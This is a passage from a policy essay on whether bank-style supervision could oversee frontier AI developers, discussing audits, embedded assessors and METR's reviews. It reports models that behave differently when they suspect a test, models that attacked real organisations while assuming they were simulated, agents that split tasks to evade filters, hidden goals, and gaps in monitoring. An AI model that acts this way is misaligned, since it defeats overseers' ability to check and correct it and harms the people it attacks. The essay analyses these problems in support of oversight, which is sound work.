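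| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of several systems; test logs; incident records; staff from several departments | Careless testing; results chosen because they look good | Faults in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, staff and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
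| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections, by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable immediately and the second by the middle of the year. They called the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible for now. They recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading companies.

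The levels don't match the five depths of checking one for one. Even in a limited audit, the auditors run new tests, which is a fairly deep method, but they test only one system and rely on the company's word about nearly everything else. In a moderate audit, they also repeat a sample of the developer's own tests (reperformance), ask many more questions, and check that the model they examined is the one in service. At the higher levels, auditors mostly search more widely and take less on trust. None of these levels requires them to build a rival version of the developer's filter.

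Brundage and colleagues worry most about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the company as a whole. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a misuse filter works well in a developer's chat product. The developer may still offer the same model to business customers with a weaker filter, or loosen the filter's settings the following week. An AI agent may split a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps that each get past the filter, or a thief may copy the model and run it without the filter.

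A generalist can guard against some of these errors by asking for a list of every version of the model in use, inside and outside the company, and marking the ones the auditors tested. The company would write the list and could leave a version out, but an auditor at the first two levels might also miss the omission.

The proposal describes what claims each level of audit can support. After a limited audit, an auditor can say at most something like "we found no sign in three weeks that this system can reliably help with new cyberattacks". After a moderate one, the auditor might be able to say that the developer's tests gave the same results when repeated and that the company followed its own rules for releasing the model. But nobody has measured whether higher-level audits find more faults, and the cost estimates are very rough. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test AI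 models, and those organisations would get more work if governments adopted the proposal.

### Putting assessors inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outsiders roughly the access that a developer's own risk staff have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors could examine live systems, read internal records, interview engineers and sit in on meetings. Under this proposal, the developer should grant every request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the assessors that reason. The developer can still refuse, though, unless a law gives assessors a right of access.

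Charnock and colleagues would start with three areas. The first is how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses for its own work, including whether the monitoring covers everything important and whether anyone follows up its alarms. The second is how the developer limits those agents' access to things such as the internet, passwords or computing power. The third is whether the models behave as intended. Assessors would look at models during training as well as afterwards, because a bad tendency can be visible halfway through training but no longer show in the finished model.

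All three are hard to check from outside. A developer could build a copy of its monitoring system for outsiders to test, but the real system changes constantly, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy matched it. Assessors working inside the company can read about the system in use, ask questions about it, repeat the developer's tests on it and run new ones.

Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because it disliked them. The assessors would have the final say on the text and would state whether the removed information mattered to their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

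Critics doubt that assessors would stay independent. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who are given a desk at the company and invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Harry Collins grew similarly fond of the physicists he studied. But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. A regulator would therefore do better to rotate its assessors than to keep them away from the staff.

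Chiodo also argues that an audit team has to mirror the development team, with an auditor for every technical role. If that were true, few public agencies could assess a frontier developer. The requirement seems too strict, since in March 2026 a single assessor found several weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring that the company didn't know about.

### Checking a developer's written case

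That assessor worked for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier AI models and has done most of the completed reviews. Many of these reviews began with a risk report, in which a developer argues that its models are safe enough. The first review of this kind was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied drafts for it with and without the passages it planned to remove.

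In a later review, METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research was very low. METR saw the report and some confidential material, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. The case relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought had too few participants, overly coarse questions and an unsuitable framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

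A generalist could have found some of these faults. Anyone can count the responses to a survey, and it takes little technical knowledge to see why a small survey is weak evidence. If 20 randomly chosen employees all said a model could not do their job, up to about 14% of all staff might still think it could.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research in question, and there were no public reports of the model automating any important field. A generalist who found the same faults but lacked this other evidence might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the model was dangerous. So an official with limited expertise can often tell that an argument is bad, but can't tell from that alone whether its conclusion is false.

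METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the support for Anthropic's case inadequate, even after allowing for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The case relied heavily on confidential evidence, and Anthropic had shared only some of it with METR.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was less thorough, and the reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. Because these experts only read a document, they couldn't tell whether the safeguards it described were actually running. They state this limit at the start, which is more helpful to an official than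 a longer report that leaves the reader to guess what was checked.

### Reviews from inside

Three other reviews took assessors into the companies.

| Developer and date | People and time | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One person from METR for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, for six days | Records of the agents that hacked Hugging Face, but not the model involved or direct data on the infrastructure |
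| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, for eleven weeks | Data on tests, computing power, headcount and AI use; about 15 interviews; the private version of the risk report |

The first visit to Anthropic is the clearest test of a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several new weaknesses, including one that could cause the monitoring to miss some of the agents' activity. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an expert without access would probably have missed it. Anthropic's own staff had also missed it, despite having access.

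At OpenAI, the assessors had so little time that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. However, they could ask how the company had compiled the records, and they got a fuller set when the first proved inadequate. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a separate review in which two outside specialists with deep access took about three weeks to find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, which the company has since extended.

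The long visit to Anthropic concerned a claim rather than a safeguard. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's best estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

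Anyone who saw both versions could have made that criticism, since it requires only knowing that 1.97 is nearly 2. Even an expert could not have found the problem from the public version alone.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR then made its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An expert team with eleven weeks and extensive confidential data could therefore say that progress had probably sped up, but not by how much.

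This uncertainty matters because Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The public cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list the important items it could and couldn't discuss. Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. That is a fair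 worry, but an official with legal powers can still use a list of what is missing to know what to demand.

Anthropic gave METR a good deal of independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces the arrangement and names two other assessors, SecureBio and Accenture. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six people from METR got company equipment, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It then criticised the company, which is some evidence against capture, but the arrangement is only a few months old.

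The assessors in these reviews found weaknesses without rebuilding the developer's control. They examined it, tested it and talked to the people who ran it. But they were all specialists, and some of them could probably have built a monitoring system of their own. The reviews therefore show what skilled assessors can find when given access, but not how much of it an ordinary examiner would have found with the same access.

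Preparing for an outside assessment led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed, which required no skill from the assessors. The company had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests after learning that its models might have reached real systems, and had found three incidents. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. An official who asks to see all of a developer's records may get the same benefit before reading any of them.

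### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being assessed, which is a problem even for a skilled assessor with full access. Bank examiners don't have this problem, because a loan behaves the same way whether or not they are looking at it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one evaluation of its behaviour, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases.

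Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. An assessor runs 1,000 cases, and the model suspects a test in 96% of them. In the other 40, the assessor should expect to see it misbehave about twice. The measured rate would then be 0.2%, when the true rate is 5%. There is also about a 13% chance that the assessor would see no misbehaviour.

The same point applies to the rule for clean records. If the model passed all 1,000 cases, an assessor might put its failure rate below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But if only 40 of the cases provide evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, the limit is about 3/40, or 7.5%.

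This is a deliberately bad case. The 96% shows only that the model considered that it might be in a test, and it may have behaved exactly as it would have anyway. It might also suspect tests just as often in ordinary use, so the tests would represent ordinary use quite well. Still, nobody can dismiss the problem, since Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

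Models may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI developer. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, so an assessor is less likely to notice the effect.

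Chiodo recommends that assessors try to watch models in ordinary use, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, points out that sampling what a model does today doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. A supervisor would need both this method and a way to look for new problems in advance, and might learn something from any difference between their results.

### Tests that were not what they seemed

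Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations during tests built by an outside partner. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

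A mistake like this makes the results hard to interpret. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is imaginary may be less dangerous than one that knows the company is real. But a model can also be too quick to accept that belief because it is convenient. An assessor who reads only the final score can't tell which of these happened and won't know to ask.

UK AISI had a similar problem, but in its case the cause was that it had deliberately given models internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute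 paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By October it had restarted most of its work, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. Since even one of the world's most expert government testers designed a test that could do harm, a new regulator with fewer specialists should probably leave tests like these to others at first.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later reran the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. They advise treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing in the test is real. This rule is useful to a generalist because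 a developer may well offer the model's belief as an excuse.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An official can't settle that dispute, but one who is told that a new model is safer can ask for the results to be split into cases where the model mentioned a possible test and cases where it didn't. If nearly all of the good behaviour comes from cases where the model mentioned a test, the improvement is much less reassuring. If there are only a handful of cases where it didn't, the test can't show whether the model improved.

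### Questions for a weak assessment

Supervisors can learn most about a test by asking whether it would have caught a model already known to be bad. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's automated tests of the model's behaviour did not detect anything severely wrong with it. A developer that reports a clean result should be able to name a faulty model or a disabled filter that failed the same test. Otherwise, nobody knows how often the test passes faulty models or filters, and a pass is only weak evidence that the one being tested is sound.

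Officials should also ask what the assessors requested and didn't get. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Officials can't do the same unless they are told about the refusals. An assessment report should also state who could change or block it, and whether they did.

When a developer last checked a control matters as well as whether the control exists. Anthropic's August report revealed that one of its misuse filters had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. An assessor who asked only whether the company had such a filter would have learned that it did, but missed the gap. An official could ask when someone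 last confirmed that the filter was working on every route to the model, and how they knew. A weekly test with a few requests that the filter should block would be enough to detect some faults.

When a conclusion depends on a number, the official should ask what the number would have been under other reasonable methods. An assessor who gives only one figure has either not tried other methods or not reported the results. METR published its range of figures without being asked.

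Officials don't have to write all of their own questions. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it sent the company a standard list, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. The answers still came from OpenAI, though, and METR had the skill to judge whether they made sense. A generalist could send the same kind of list to every developer, compare the replies, and give the strangest ones to a specialist. If a written answer later turns out to be false, the developer also can't say that the official misunderstood.

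## How far the comparison with banks holds

The assessors who found weaknesses at AI developers were mostly specialists, and the developers had agreed to give them access. A public supervisor would have stronger legal powers but, at first, probably less skill. Whether governments should build one on the banking model depends partly on how much of the evidence from banks applies to AI.

### The case for supervision

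Wills argues that supervision suits industries in which firms know more than the government. Legislators who write detailed rules for a technology they don't understand will get some of them wrong, whereas supervisors can collect information before deciding what to require. Under Wills's plan, the law would let developers train a model above some threshold of computing power only if they submitted to supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly read reports and pass on good safety practices. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about models' new abilities before the public did.

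In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that giving officials so much discretion is risky. Wills considers it justified only if supervision could achieve its goals, no other form of regulation could, and those goals outweigh the risks of discretion. Wills thinks AI meets all three conditions, but it is hard to show in advance that supervision would work. Governments supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where firms also know more than officials, but those industries have had decades to work out what a safe product looks like. Officials also learn from access only if they can understand what they see, so Wills wants the agency to compete for technical staff by offering them public purpose and real authority.

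Bennett builds on this in an essay on "dedicated continuous supervision", in which a permanent team follows each developer year-round. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banking groups. An AI team would start with the developer's own process for managing risk and go deeper where necessary, for example by trying to replicate a surprising safety test. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it depends on somebody noticing that a result is surprising. A developer that reported a 99% block rate every quarter might never trigger the deeper check, so the team should also check some results at random.

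Bennett concedes that AI lacks the widely agreed measures of risk that finance and nuclear power have, but thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. The lack of agreed measures does count against fixed rules, but it also makes supervision harder, because examiners have to rely more on their own judgement. Bank examiners' ratings were inconsistent even with agreed measures.

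Bennett replies to most objections that other kinds of regulation have the same problems and less information to solve them with. Regulatory capture is the exception, because supervisors have a lot of discretion, work closely with the firm and do much of their work in secret. Bennett repeats remedies that Wills collected, such as moving supervisors to another firm at least every five years, making them wait before they take a job at a firm they supervised, and appointing a devil's advocate.

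### The case for an independent body

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that the United States should not give this job to a government agency. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so an AI agency would too. Developers already have elaborate internal controls. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But according to Gadinis, no one independent checks that developers follow their procedures. Gadinis therefore proposes that an independent board write a standard and that auditors check developers against it.

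Gadinis uses international accounting as a model. In 1973, the profession's own bodies set up a committee to write standards. In 2001 it became a full-time board whose members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

But government agencies were important to that success. By Gadinis's own account, the committee changed because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, refused to recognise its rules until it did. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* explains that in the United States, the SEC decides whether a private board's rules count as "generally accepted" accounting principles. The White House now controls the SEC too, so a private AI board that needed an agency's recognition would not be free of political influence. The government has also replaced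 nearly all of the board that oversees American auditors. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, expresses doubt that a board's make-up alone can secure its independence. It recommends that institutions with a record of serving the public interest run the tests, and that agreements tie developers' funding to access to their models.

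Another problem with Gadinis's plan is that nobody yet knows what a good standard for a misuse filter would require. Auditors who only checked that a developer had followed a procedure could end up certifying compliance that exists only on paper. One of Gadinis's best examples of outside scrutiny comes from a government team, AISI, which ran its own tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards.

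In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes a compromise based on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. An industry-funded body would write rules and examine developers. Most of its board members would be independent of the industry, and the president could not dismiss them. If the body failed to write an adequate rule, a government supervisor could write one instead.

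The plan's main advantage in closing the expertise gap is that an industry body could pay engineers more than the government is likely to. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. Twenty engineers for each of six developers would cost about $120 million a year, which Thomas would raise through a levy on companies that provide computing power. Some of the expertise gap would remain, because the government supervisor would still have to judge whether the industry body was doing its job. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government examine developers itself and also choose the auditors for some of their private audits. That fits the evidence from Gujarat better than letting developers choose all their auditors.

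Whoever assesses an AI company's risk controls will need more than a place inside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) identifies three things that bank supervisors have and that Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators leaves out: pay that does not come from the firm, a known series of increasingly strong responses, and the power to stop something. The point about pay is a little unfair to METR, which took no money from Anthropic, but the other two are serious gaps. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract could fill them until a law does. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house examined its member banks by agreement and could expel those that failed the examination.

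### Whether tests can reassure anyone

Supporters of an agency and of an independent body both assume that a competent outsider can learn something reliable by testing an AI system. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) rejects this assumption, arguing that a safety test is useful only if a theory connects its result to untested cases. Because force equals mass times acceleration, for example, a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should also withstand one at 30. No such theory exists for deep learning, the method behind modern AI models, which picks up whatever statistical patterns fit the training data. A talking toy could pass a safety test by refusing every request that contains the word "help", if all the dangerous requests in the test happened to contain it. The toy might then answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". On this view, a regulator that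 approves AI systems based on test results gives the public false comfort, however carefully it follows its procedures.

More expertise would not solve this problem for a supervisor, because the experts don't have the theory either. But the argument proves less than Stanovsky and colleagues claim. A failed test is informative without any theory, and statistics can make a passed test informative too. If the filter doesn't fail on any of a random sample of users' real requests, its failure rate on such requests is probably below a limit that can be calculated without knowing how the filter works inside.

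Stanovsky and colleagues answer a similar suggestion by pointing out that developers adjust their models until they pass a test, which makes the test less informative each time. That is a good reason to keep writing new tests. Their argument is stronger when attackers are involved, because attackers look for requests unlike any in the sample. For dangerous uses, Stanovsky and colleagues would require active human oversight instead of relying on tests. That may help, but the experiments on debate and consultancy showed that non-experts often fail to notice when an expert is wrong.

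### Six ways in which developers differ from banks

Findings about how banks respond to supervisors apply fairly well to AI developers, because they are also companies whose managers want to make money. The research on banks is less useful for estimating how accurately examiners can judge AI risks.

Banks measure most of their losses in money, so an examiner can add the losses from a bad mortgage and a failed trade and compare the total with another bank's. There is no common unit for AI risks such as help with a biological weapon, a break-in by an AI agent and a model that deceives its developer. A regulator therefore can't easily tell whether a developer with a weak filter and good monitoring is safer than one with a good filter and weak monitoring. Behn and colleagues compare different banks' figures for the same borrower, but AI regulators can use this method only in a weaker form, comparing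 developers on one narrow measure at a time.

Both industries have plenty of small failures, and an AI supervisor should be able to learn from them if it hears about them. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach in Australia. One reason may be that the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. Calomiris and Carlson's finding that unpublished figures helped to predict banks' troubles should also apply to AI, because a log of small failures is the same sort of evidence. The finding that supervisory ratings are excellent predictors of failure in a bank's final year does not apply, because it rests on hundreds of failed banks and AI examiners have no comparable set of disasters to learn from.

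Periodic examinations are less useful for AI because it changes so quickly. If a developer updates its filter every week, a yearly examination covers one version in 52. Even people inside a company can fall behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The same researchers want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Rezende and Wu found that banks had fewer bad loans when examinations were about 100 days closer together. Their finding is a weak guide for AI, because a filter could change many times in 100 days. Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors did not keep up with its growth, is probably a more relevant example.

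Few firms develop frontier AI, so supervisors can watch each one closely. Bennett counts three to six in the United States, and a regulator could give each a team of 20 with fewer people than the EU's AI Office employs. But examiners learn by comparing firms, and researchers need many firms to find out which kinds of supervision work, so having few makes both harder. Hirtle and colleagues found that closer attention makes banks safer, but this is weaker evidence for AI because the finding does not cover the very largest banks, which are a closer match for frontier developers than the banks studied.

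Capital allows bank supervisors to make mistakes without a disaster. If an examiner underestimates a bank's losses by 2% of its assets, and the owners' capital is 8%, the depositors still lose nothing. An AI developer can set money aside to compensate victims, but the money won't stop an attack. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes buffers and stress tests for frontier AI, modelled on those that financial regulators built after 2008, and presents them as a specification for governments and developers to criticise and pilot. For now, the closest equivalents are gradual releases and limits on who can use a model. These protect people only while the developer can still withdraw the model, which is impossible once the public can download it. Hirtle and colleagues could express the benefit of extra supervision as an amount of capital, but the same calculation fails for AI because it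 has no comparable buffer.

Finally, an AI model, unlike a loan, may behave differently when tested. Deterrence works on banks because a bank that makes fewer bad loans for fear of an examination is safer. If a model behaves well only when its input resembles a test, it isn't safe the rest of the time. The evidence on deterrence should therefore apply to a developer's managers, but it doesn't apply to the model. Surprise checks, which are useful against auditors, also lose some of their value if the model can recognise a test from its content.

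### Doubling the hours on two controls

Suppose a regulator doubles the hours it spends on both a developer's misuse filter and the developer's claim that its newest model has no hidden goals (aims the model conceals from people).

Banking offers a rough guide for the filter. In the study by Hirtle and colleagues, about twice as many supervisory hours were associated with bad-loan ratios 15% to 25% lower. If doubling the hours cut the filter's miss rate by 20%, from 1% to 0.8%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 55% chance of getting through at least once, down from 63%.

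The examiners could achieve more by looking for new kinds of failure, because the developer can fix a flaw once it knows about it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods and try to get around a model's safeguards as an attacker would. Suppose the filter has one serious flaw, affecting one of 100 kinds of disguised request, and each kind takes ten hours to test. Examiners who chose which kinds to test at random would have a 20% chance of finding the flaw in 200 hours and a 40% chance in 400. A developer that expected the longer search would also have more reason to find the flaw first. By the earlier deterrence formula, doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed to prevent skimping.

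Extra hours would probably be much less useful for testing the claim about hidden goals. Suppose the first 200 hours of testing had only a 5% chance of exposing a model's hidden goal, because the model usually recognises a test. If another 200 hours gave an independent 5% chance, the total would rise to just under 10%. But a model that recognised the first tests would probably recognise more tests of the same kind, so the extra hours might add almost nothing.

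The table shows how confident a regulator should be in each claim after finding nothing wrong. It assumes that the regulator was 90% confident to begin with and that a sound filter or model always passes.

| Claim | After 200 hours | After 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The filter has no serious flaw of this kind | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| The model has no hidden goals | 90.5% | 90.5% to 90.9% |

These detection rates are invented, but planting faults, the test suggested earlier for examiners, would also measure the real rate for filters. A regulator could run the same kind of test on models that a developer had trained to conceal a goal. However, a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find than a planted one.

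The regulator would probably do better to spend its extra hours on the evidence and safeguards around the claim. UK AISI lists four places to look for signs of trouble: a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. The institute expects the foundations of current oversight to erode and thinks newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. An examiner who can't interpret a model's computations can still find out which of the four the developer monitors, who follows up the warnings, and whether anyone has checked that the monitoring still works after a change in training.

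The examiner can also find out what the model would be able to do if the claim were false. For example, the examiner could spend the extra hours testing whether the model can get the company's passwords or change the system that monitors it. If it can, the developer has a fault to fix, whatever the model's goals are.
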